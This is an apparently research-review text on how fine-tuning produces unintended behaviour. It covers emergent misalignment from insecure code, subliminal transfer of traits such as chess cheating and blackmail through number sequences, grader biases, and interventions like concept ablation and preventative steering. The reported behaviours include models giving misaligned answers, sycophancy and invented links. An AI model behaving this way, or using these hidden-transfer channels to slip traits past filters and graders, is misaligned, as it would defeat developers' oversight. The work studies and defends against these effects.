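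The filtered model learned to predict insecure code about as well as the model trained after random removal, with a perplexity of 1.760 compared with 1.766 (lower is better). This suggests that the filter did not work simply by removing most of the insecure code. It is the best evidence that alignment with toxic features identifies the examples that do the most harm.

A language model that scored the examples for danger did almost as well, leaving 59 misaligned answers. It may have been at a disadvantage because its instructions listed violence, sexual content and criminal planning but excluded code that was merely buggy or poorly written. A judge instructed to look for security vulnerabilities would be a fairer comparison.

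### What would separate the two explanations

The two explanations are compatible. Overlap could explain why training on insecure code strengthens a toxic persona. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from co-occurrence in the training data, for instance on forums where people discuss bad code angrily, but they did not measure how often this co-occurrence happens. They also acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational, since they never changed the overlap to see whether misalignment changed with it.

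The persona and overlap explanations differ mainly on whether the toxic features help the model learn the task. Under the persona explanation, they help because a malicious character is more likely to write insecure code. Under the overlap explanation, they become more active even if they don't help.

To test whether the toxic persona itself makes insecure code more likely, a researcher could subtract the insecure-code direction from the toxic one and steer the original model with what remains. If insecure code became more likely, the persona itself would be contributing. Steering with the full toxic direction wouldn't settle the question. Cosine similarity is symmetrical, so if the two directions overlap, steering along the toxic one also pushes the insecure-code feature, and both explanations predict the same result.

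Another approach is to hold the toxic features at their original level during fine-tuning. If these features help with the task, the model should take longer to learn to write insecure code. If they are only a side effect, it should learn about as quickly and stay better behaved in conversation.

Researchers could also fine-tune a model on data that overlaps with toxic features but that a well-meaning assistant might write, such as lists of insults for training a content filter. If the model became broadly misaligned, that would favour the overlap explanation.

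Betley and colleagues' educational dataset comes close to this test. It uses the same code as the main experiment, so the code's features presumably overlap with toxic ones to the same extent, but training on it didn't cause broad misalignment. This favours the persona explanation, unless the user's request made the push α much smaller. Measuring how much the insecure-code features change after each kind of training would show whether this happened.

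### Predicting which of two features a model will use

Every answer in the insecure-code data contains a vulnerability and harms a user who didn't ask for insecure code. A model could generalise from either property. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem in classifiers to predict which of two such properties a model will learn.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model classified these by language and ignored whether the text was code. They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including tone, formality, lying and text in capitals. For each pair, they trained on both possible combinations, so a second classifier learned to distinguish English code from Spanish prose.

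They found that one number per feature, its strength *s*, predicted most of the results:

preference for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

The preference is in log-odds, so a difference of 3 in strength means the model favours the stronger feature by about 20 to 1. When the researchers left out a pair of features and estimated the strengths from the rest, they predicted the winner correctly 92.4% of the time. Language and leetspeak (text that replaces some letters with digits) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest.

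One number can't fully describe a feature's strength, because strength depends on how features are paired and on the method used. The model learned mood when one class was confident and happy and the other was hedged and sad, but it learned confidence when the classes were confident and sad versus hedged and happy. The rankings from fine-tuning and from linear probes agreed only moderately. AI systems wrote much of the code for these experiments without detailed human review, so the exact figures are provisional.

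Harmful advice was a weak feature for the classifiers, yet harmfulness spreads surprisingly far in emergent misalignment. This may be because the classifiers had to choose between two features, whereas GPT-4o could learn both the coding habit and the harmful behaviour. Model size may also matter, since harmfulness was a stronger feature in a 27-billion-parameter model. Nobody has shown that a feature's strength in classifiers predicts how far a chat model's behaviour will spread, so a low score for harmfulness is no reason to consider a dataset safe.

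### Linear readability as a predictor

For facts, a measurement made before fine-tuning can predict a good deal about how the training will spread. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then taught the model the labels for some places, presenting them as facts from an invented novel and never mentioning continents. They tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also choose "crab" for Munich.

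It could do so only by using an association it already had between the two cities. To measure how accessible the association was beforehand, they trained a linear probe to read the continent from the original model's activation for each place name. They define the relation's pre-linearity as the probe's accuracy on unseen places minus the accuracy from always guessing the most common answer.

Across 70 relations in each of eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, pre-linearity had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new subjects. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the relation, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how often the subjects appeared in a large text corpus.

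Recall was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63–0.74 that fell to 0.40–0.58 after controlling for pre-linearity. A model may therefore be able to recall a fact but unable to use it when learning something new.

The probe also partly predicted the models' errors. When a fine-tuned model chose the wrong label, Mehri and Schütze translated it back to the answer it stood for, so "zebra" became "Asia". The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

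Some of the correlation is unsurprising, because the probe and the fine-tuned model were trained on the same subjects and then had to sort new ones into the same groups. But fine-tuning changed all the model's weights, so it could have grouped the subjects non-linearly, and the results suggest that it mostly did not. The study doesn't establish that linear structure causes the generalisation. To show this, researchers would need to make a relation more or less linear without changing how accurately the model recalls it.

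The result concerns facts, but a similar test could be run for behaviour. Before fine-tuning a model on several datasets, a researcher could measure how easily a linear probe distinguishes malicious from well-meaning answers in each. If the datasets where the probe worked best later caused the most misalignment, developers could use it to identify risky datasets before training on them. Until someone runs the test, it would be unwise to assume that personas spread the way facts do.

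### Broad shifts from data that looks harmless

OpenAI suggests predicting the effect of fine-tuning by asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on". The question also applies to harmless data. If people from one period or profession were especially likely to give certain answers, training on those answers might make a model write more like them on other subjects.

Minegishi and colleagues mention an example that fits this prediction. Models fine-tuned to prefer bold choices later described themselves as bold, although that description never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that "bold" lies close to such choices in the model's activations because the two often occur together in text. The persona explanation accounts for the result equally well, since someone who makes bold choices would probably describe themselves as bold.

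Betley and colleagues used lists of numbers to produce a more worrying shift. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", asked it to continue number sequences, and collected 14,927 examples. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on the sequences. This copy gave misaligned answers to the usual questions, particularly when the questions were formatted like the training data. Sequences that GPT-4o generated without the instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no effect.

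The sequences often contained numbers with bad connotations, such as 666 and 911, so a person might have noticed something odd. A researcher could test whether those numbers cause the misalignment by replacing them with neutral ones. If the misalignment remained, the effect would resemble subliminal learning, the subject of the next section, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

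Some changes after harmless training have causes other than learned associations. Wang and colleagues found that 5 to 10 training steps on ordinary human-written answers could make GPT-4o slightly incoherent, and some of its answers then scored as misaligned, even though the toxic persona latent stayed fairly inactive. Both problems decreased when they had GPT-4o lightly rewrite the human answers before training, often with barely noticeable changes. The cause may be the difference between human writing and the model's own, in which case removing harmful examples would do little to fix it.

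Harmless data can also strengthen a fault the model already has. A version of GPT-4o without safety training had a misalignment score of 7%, partly because it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning it on benign human data as much as tripled that score, mostly because the model gave more of the same kinds of bad answers. A developer who tests only the fine-tuned model could blame the new data for a problem that existed before fine-tuning.

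## How associations pass from one model to the next

In Betley and colleagues' experiment with number sequences, one copy of GPT-4o wrote the data and another copy learned from it. Developers do something similar when they train a new model on an older model's answers, so an association can outlast the model that first learned it. Four claims make up the argument that an unnoticed association could misdirect the development of more capable systems:

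- Models write training data, grade other models' outputs and do some of the research behind their successors.
- The associations these models have learned affect that work.
- Developers check the work only for the properties they thought of.
- The next model learns the rest along with what the developers wanted.

Suppose a model associates a confident tone with sound research. When it grades the next model's reports during training, it gives confident ones higher scores, so the next model learns to write them. When that model helps researchers choose between projects, it favours the ones with the most confident write-ups. Nobody chose this preference, and a test of factual accuracy might not detect it. Most unnoticed associations would do far less damage, but the argument holds if even a few harmful ones survive from one generation to the next.

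### What models already do

Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from developers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how outputs a model writes during reinforcement learning can become examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. OpenAI also used Codex, its coding tool, to search those outputs for the cause of a fault. *Mechanist* (2026), a research paper, presents an AI system that studies how models work and lets users step in at any stage.

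SFT data can strongly affect how a model behaves. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of two Gemini models with versions that had been through only pre-training and SFT. Both scored similarly on tests of cheating, unsafe answers and other misbehaviour. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models.

These self-reported accounts show that models do such work, but not what share of it they do. Even a large share may not mean much influence, since a model that ranks ten research proposals could affect what a laboratory studies more than one that writes most of the laboratory's code.

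### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked the team to include those words in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

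Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which prompted the model to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is a lift of about 27, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response without that personality.

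To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but mentioning them counted as a sign of playfulness.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. The parallel rise supports this, although a second cause acting on both settings would produce the same pattern. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

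The habit also appeared in later training data. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs also appeared, but most of those mentions were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

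OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Such an instruction can suppress the words in one product, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

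The goblin association is easier to find than most because users notice the word, a program can count it across millions of responses, and a filter can remove it. Even so, about four months passed between the first count and the end of the Nerdy personality. No single word reveals a tendency to trust confident reports, so someone would have to suspect that tendency before they could measure it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

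In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
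3. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student is another copy of the original model and never sees the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In the best-known case, the student favoured owls about 60% of the time, according to 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Evans, who worked on the original research, explains there that the effect depends on both models sharing a base model. Numbers from a GPT model did not pass the preference to a Llama model. If the numbers had some hidden meaning related to owls, Llama should have picked it up too, since it learned from text similar to GPT's.

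A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the model's preference for owls is w₁ and the number it outputs is w₁ + w₂. Raising the teacher's w₁ by 0.1 raises both by 0.1. If we train a student from the same base only to match the teacher's numbers, gradient descent adds 0.05 to each of its weights, so its preference for owls rises by half as much as the teacher's. But if the student came from a different base and output w₂ − w₁, the same increase in its numbers would lower its preference for owls by 0.05.

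The general result is similar. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small step ε in the direction *u*. If the student takes one small gradient step, with learning rate η, to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs, its change in weights Δθ satisfies:

Δθ · u ≈ ηε Σ ‖J(x)u‖² ≥ 0

J(x) is the table showing how much each output on input *x* changes with each weight, and the sum runs over the training inputs. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If a small gradient step on questions about owls gave the teacher a preference for owls, the student's loss on those questions cannot rise, to a first approximation. The proof requires both models to start from the same weights.

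The result does not determine how far the student will move, and it may hardly move at all. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that language models acquired the teacher's trait when trained with Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight. Models trained with plain gradient descent matched the teacher's numbers about as well but did not acquire the trait. Other researchers report that plain gradient descent can transfer the trait after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this.

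### Token entanglement and other explanations

One proposed explanation is token entanglement. A language model's output layer has a direction for each token, and a token's score depends on how well the current activation aligns with its direction. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so many of these directions overlap, and moving the activation along one can raise another token's score. Minegishi and colleagues describe the same spillover between features. If the directions for "owl" and "087" overlap, a teacher that favours owls will write "087" slightly more often, and training a student to write "087" will push it towards owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Zur and colleagues, who found that putting "087" in a prompt can make a model favour owls.

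*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested the idea causally. The researchers trained a student on data from a teacher with a favourite number, then replaced the output direction for that number with others whose overlap they set. Without overlap, none of the preference passed to the student. Across 27 directions, more overlap generally meant a larger increase in the score, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the effect was small with ordinary number sequences, and the paper doesn't claim that entanglement is the main way preferences pass.

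Schrodi and colleagues provide the best evidence against entanglement as the main cause. When they excluded entangled tokens from the training data, the trait still passed to the student. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Leaving these positions out of training removed most of the effect.

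Blank and colleagues propose that numbers can pass on a preference because the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and the student learns a similar shift by imitating the numbers. When they removed this direction from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the effect. Across 16 animals, a preference was more likely to pass if steering the original model along its direction worked (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering did not work and the preference did not pass.

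If a student model learns a direction from its teacher, it should also learn related concepts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher told to prefer emerald can increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Amjith and colleagues found that a teacher told to hate cats can produce students that say they love them. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher told to love cats and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for crimson, which students named as their favourite colour 65% of the time when the teacher was told to love it and 3% when the teacher was told to hate it. A developer who knows the teacher's trait may therefore be unable to predict what the student will learn.

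### How fragile the effect is, and how far it reaches

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank *r* limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the rank. When they trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the share of answers containing "wolf" was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% for the original model. They trained and tested the rank-32 students with the same system prompt, and removing it for the test cut the rate to 13%.

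Training all the weights eliminated the effect in their experiments and in those of Blank and colleagues. If laboratories train their main models this way, a preference for owls may be unlikely to pass through lists of numbers. But the effect may not be just an artefact of LoRA, because it also occurs in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, and OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method.

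The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in text, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, filtering out anything about counting or spelling. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student trained on the original model's answers did not improve. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat in a computer chess game and trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

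Researchers also tried to pass on a skill the student lacked, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens did moderately well, with an R² of 0.38 compared with the teacher's 0.92. A student that saw only the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but scored 0.00. New skills may therefore be much harder to pass on through ordinary text than tendencies the student already has.

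### Associations in model graders

A grader can pass on an association without writing any training data, because it determines which answers the next model learns to imitate. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models (models trained to score answers) did little better than chance on a 2025 benchmark that controlled for style. They had used style as a substitute for quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested chat and reward models for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong ones were susceptible to several.

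*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that answer-order bias has almost disappeared in the five 2026 models it tested as graders, but that verbosity still biased all five. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) seems to contradict the verbosity finding. It reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 graders it tested, though it warns against generalising from a single scoring method.

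These results are hard to compare because a longer answer may be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. But Claude and GPT-4o penalized padding and still rewarded real completeness, as a good grader should. A cleaner test is to lengthen an answer without changing its meaning. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) did this with models that judge both images and text, and found them more vulnerable to length than to the order of the answers. The models also tended to score their own outputs higher.

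Graders may also favour the style of particular models. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), familiarity with a model's style was associated with about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and with 4–16% for individual models. A grader with this bias could help an older model's habits survive even if the new training data contained none of that model's text. Correcting one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising length can push a model towards flattery or expressed confidence, because reward models associate all three with quality.

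### Would ordinary safeguards stop it?

The obvious safeguard is to filter out examples of the unwanted trait. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* tested this with two habits of Gemini models: doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. The team had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 10,000 prompts from the training data of the open model Olmo 3, then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the answers. The newly trained model acquired both habits.

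Date confusion seemed to come mainly from 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with the ones from Olmo's data removed the confusion. The same was true of blackmail and 540 role-play prompts. One explanation is that traces of each habit remained in the other answers, and the model followed them when it had no better example.

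This result also weakens the case for relying on different base models. The two Gemini models started from different weights, so the mathematical result above doesn't apply, and Google DeepMind treats the transfer as evidence against subliminal learning. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the data probably contained subtle associations in meaning that the filters missed. If so, a model with a different base could learn them too.

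Using another company's model as the teacher worked for these two habits. However, the students' scores tended to follow their teacher's, so a developer who changes teachers may exchange one set of habits for another. When Google DeepMind replaced Gemini's answers at random with those from another source, date confusion fell roughly in proportion, but blackmail persisted even when fewer of Gemini's answers remained. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

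Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes, because a majority vote would not correct an error that nearly all of them share. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* changed the emotional tone of answers and found that some rewrites changed almost every grader's verdict, while others changed almost none.

Human review caught the goblins, which users and employees noticed first, but it would not have caught a preference for owls in lists of numbers. To test whether a grader favours confident research reports, people could rewrite some reports in a more cautious tone without changing the findings and see whether the scores fall, though someone would first have to think of confidence as a possible problem.

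### Whether an association fades or grows

An association can misdirect several generations of models only if each model passes it to the next. Many of the experiments suggest that it would fade. In letter counting, the best student gained 32.5 percentage points and its teacher had gained 67.9, so the student acquired about 48% of its teacher's improvement. If each later student also acquired 48% of its teacher's improvement, the third student in line would have about 11% of the original gain.

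A grader can reverse this decline. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a quirk, and a grader compares answers in random pairs. If it picks the answer with the quirk 55% of the time when only one has it, the quirk will appear in about 1.1% of the winning answers. If the model learns to match the winners and the process repeats, the rate will reach about 6% after 20 rounds. A bias barely noticeable in one comparison can therefore have a large effect over a long training run. The Nerdy reward probably made goblins more common in a similar way.

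Some habits may also get stronger from one model to the next without a grader. In Google DeepMind's experiments, student models tended to be less confused about the date than their teachers but more prone to blackmail. Each experiment covered only one step from teacher to student, so it is unclear whether blackmail would keep increasing if those students became teachers.

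## Preventing unwanted associations during training

By the time someone notices an unwanted association in a model, its successor may already be being trained on its answers. Developers can act earlier by auditing the training data and choosing an intervention before training, then checking the trained model for anything they missed.

### How a reward strengthens correlated properties

Post-training often relies on a reward r(x, y), a score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The aim is a model π that earns a high reward while staying close to the starting model π₀, so training maximises:

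E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for the same answers differ, and β sets the cost of that difference. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use the known solution to this problem to explain how a model learns properties that nobody meant to reward:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

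Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is the best possible model, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting that into the original objective turns it, for each prompt, into:

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models match, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

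Bhalla and colleagues then treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as helpfulness, politeness and bold text:

log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here cᵢ is the score for concept *i*, and K(x) doesn't depend on the answer. Every concept that contributes to the reward changes the model, even if nobody wanted it to. Suppose two answers are equally helpful and equally likely under the starting model, but the one with bold text earns 0.2 more reward. If β is 0.1, the trained model will be e², or about 7, times as likely to give the answer with bold text as the other one.

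Training can reward bold text by accident. Developers usually infer the reward from preference data, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. If the preferred answers tend to be both more helpful and more heavily formatted, a reward for formatting fits the data nearly as well as a reward for helpfulness. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, has the same weakness. Its reward is the log of how much more likely the model is to give an answer than a fixed reference model is, and training fits that reward to the same kind of data.

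The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approaches. It also splits the reward into a sum, which assumes that the concepts are independent. The interventions below tend to fail when the concepts are dependent.

### Auditing a preference dataset

The formula suggests looking for concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers before training starts. Bhalla and colleagues did this for Dolci, an open dataset behind the Olmo 3 models with about 260,000 preference pairs. Automated rules and an AI judge supplied most of the preferences, so an association in the judge could enter the data unnoticed. The main audit had six steps:

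1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's sample answers, then train a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on the model's activations.
2. Group latents that tend to fire on the same texts. This gave 814 clusters, each a candidate concept.
3. Sort the preference pairs into 512 groups by the clusters active in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred.
4. Score each cluster on each pair. The score is the number of latents that pass a firing threshold only in the preferred answer, minus the number that pass only in the rejected one, divided by the size of the cluster.
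5. Compare the average score inside each group of pairs with the average outside it, using a Welch test, which allows the two sets to have different variances.
6. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data, keep effects that have the same sign in both, and rank them by the smaller of the two.

For example, if 6 of a cluster's 20 latents pass only in the preferred answer and 2 pass only in the rejected one, the score is 0.2. If the score averages 0.2 for pairs of answers about medicine and 0.05 for other pairs, the effect is 0.15. Comparing with other pairs is necessary because preferred answers may be longer throughout the dataset, which would raise the scores of many clusters at once. Step 3 ignores the preference because clusters formed from the differences between answers would be certain to show those differences.

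The test covers up to 417,000 combinations of cluster and group. An effect that is pure noise has the same sign in both halves half the time, so the sign check removes only about half of such effects, and the ranking has to filter out the rest. The autoencoder also averaged 128 active latents per token, which may be too few. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of mixed features below about 200 in two smaller models, so some clusters could mix concepts that the audit was supposed to separate.

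A second version of the audit first finds prompts that strongly express some concept, then tests how the preferred and rejected answers to them differ. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless ones. A count of refusals across the whole dataset would combine both kinds of refusal.

### What the audit found

To test the predictions, the team trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The main audit's predictions for each cluster matched the observed changes with an R² of 0.9. The prompt-based version reached 0.58, partly because many of its prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. The comparison used prompts from Dolci itself, so it is weaker evidence about how the model would change on other kinds of prompt.

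The most serious finding was a set of examples in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard tests. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so at least part of the change was a general decline in refusals.

The prompt-based audit found narrower problems. Some examples rewarded fan fiction on questionable subjects, and others rewarded agreeing with a user's speculative claims about physics. The model also became better at naming the benchmark a test question came from, which makes its scores on that benchmark less trustworthy. It added more web links to answers on sensitive subjects, and almost all of the links were invented.

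### Four interventions on planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues describe several interventions as ways of "explaining away" a concept. If something else already accounts for the concept during training, the model has less to gain from making it a general habit. They compared four:

- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted trait.
- Steering adds the trait's direction to the activations during training.
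- Token filtering removes the words that express the trait from the training signal.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward, giving r′ = r − λs, where *s* is the score and λ sets the size of the correction.

The team altered about 5% of Dolci's sample answers and 5% of its preference pairs to create traits with a known cause. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding a position on disputed questions, and working the word "goblin" into explanations, a reference to OpenAI's goblins. The model trained on the goblin data discussed goblins in 50% of its answers to OLMES, a set of general ability tests.

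All four methods reduced the planted traits. Token filtering was less reliable for broad traits, which is unsurprising because a trait like overconfidence isn't confined to particular words. The other three methods worked more consistently, though their results also varied with the trait. The test was favourable, however, because the team knew exactly what they had planted and could write a prompt or find a direction for it, and because GPT-4.1 models both wrote the planted examples and judged the results.

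### Traits that come with others

The next tests used habits that models learn from Dolci without anyone planting them, starting with bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. A program can count these, so the results don't depend on an AI judge. Token filtering and reward shaping were the most effective, usually with little loss of accuracy on OLMES.

However, targeting one kind of formatting also reduced the others. A linear probe trained to find bold text behaved more like a probe for formatting in general. Latents from the sparse autoencoder were more specific but reduced formatting less overall. Feature splitting could explain both results, since a latent for bold text in one context would not affect tables but would also miss bold text in other contexts.

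When the team tried to restore refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only stop a model from learning what is in the data, whereas a larger λ can push the model in the opposite direction. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the team dropped it from this comparison.

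Steering towards refusal on the preferred answers also worked poorly. Those answers often complied with the request, so training could reduce the loss by making the model less sensitive to the refusal direction, and the direction did become less effective at producing refusals. Steering on the rejected answers worked better, because it accounted for the refusals that the data was training the model to avoid.

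The interventions were weakest on the narrow problems. The team reported its best method for each of the four, and only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. Removing the fan fiction examples from the preference data did not solve the fan fiction problem, perhaps because the earlier training data contained many more of them. Sycophancy was already common before DPO. Raising λ only returned it to about that level, and large values reduced accuracy. Intervening in one stage of training can't be expected to remove a habit from an earlier stage.

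### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It makes an unwanted concept unavailable while the model learns:

1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations, either with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most.
2. Decide which of them represent unwanted concepts.
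3. During fine-tuning, remove those directions from the activations at the chosen layers.
4. Use the fine-tuned model without the ablation.

For a direction *d* of length 1, the ablation replaces an activation *h* with h′ = h − d(d · h). Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which measure how a small change would affect the loss. Since h′ doesn't change when *h* moves along *d*, the gradient at *h* has no component in that direction:

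∇h = ∇h′ − d(d · ∇h′)

The training examples therefore don't directly push the earlier layers to strengthen the concept at that point. Later layers have to learn the task without that concept.

In the insecure-code experiment, ordinary fine-tuning left a 32-billion-parameter model giving misaligned answers to 4.0% of general questions. The PCA version of CAFT cut this to 0.5% and the autoencoder version to 2.4%, according to comparison figures in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026). Both versions also made the model worse at its intended task, writing vulnerable code, which it did on 93.9% of test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 84.8% with the PCA version and 87.3% with the autoencoder version.

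This drawback may arise because ablation removes the whole concept, including any legitimate use of it. For example, a medical model trained without access to a "danger" direction might learn less about drug interactions. CAFT also depends on someone recognising the unwanted concept in step 2. If the ablated direction covers only part of that concept, training can strengthen the rest of it.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

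Persona vectors are directions for character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (stating false information as fact). Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025. Each is a difference of means between answers that show the trait and answers that do not.

The same vectors can help predict, before training, how a dataset will change a trait. The researcher measures how far each answer in the dataset lies along the vector, subtracts the same measurement for the model's own answer to the same prompt, and averages the results. If the dataset's answers average 4.0 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own average 2.5, training should make the model more sycophantic. Using the same prompts matters because some topics raise the measurement no matter who writes the answer. Researchers can also rank examples by this difference to decide which to inspect or remove,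 much as Minegishi and colleagues filtered data by its alignment with toxic features.

This prediction covers only traits that have a vector, and it has the same weaknesses as difference-of-means directions. If the sycophantic examples used to build the vector were also longer than the other examples, the prediction could wrongly flag a dataset of long, honest answers as risky.

Preventative steering uses the vector during training:

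1. Choose a layer and a strength *m* for the persona vector *v*.
2. Add *m v* to the activations there while the model trains on the dataset.
3. Stop adding it when training ends.

Unlike CAFT, which removes a concept during training, preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. The vector already makes the sycophantic answers in the data more likely, so the weights need to change less to produce them.

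Chen, Arditi and colleagues preferred steering during training to subtracting the vector from the finished model because it preserved the model's abilities better. Bhalla and colleagues tested the same idea, and their results support using it against planted traits. But it failed with refusals, which shows that training can also make the steering direction less effective.

Preventative steering could also have side effects on safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that the original work did not test whether the method changes how readily a model refuses harmful requests, although other forms of steering can have unintended effects on safety. The paper tests this for the sycophancy and hallucination vectors on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The concern is reasonable because, if a persona vector overlaps with the refusal direction, training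 on one could change the other.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt, trains on the original answers, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so the model learns less from them.

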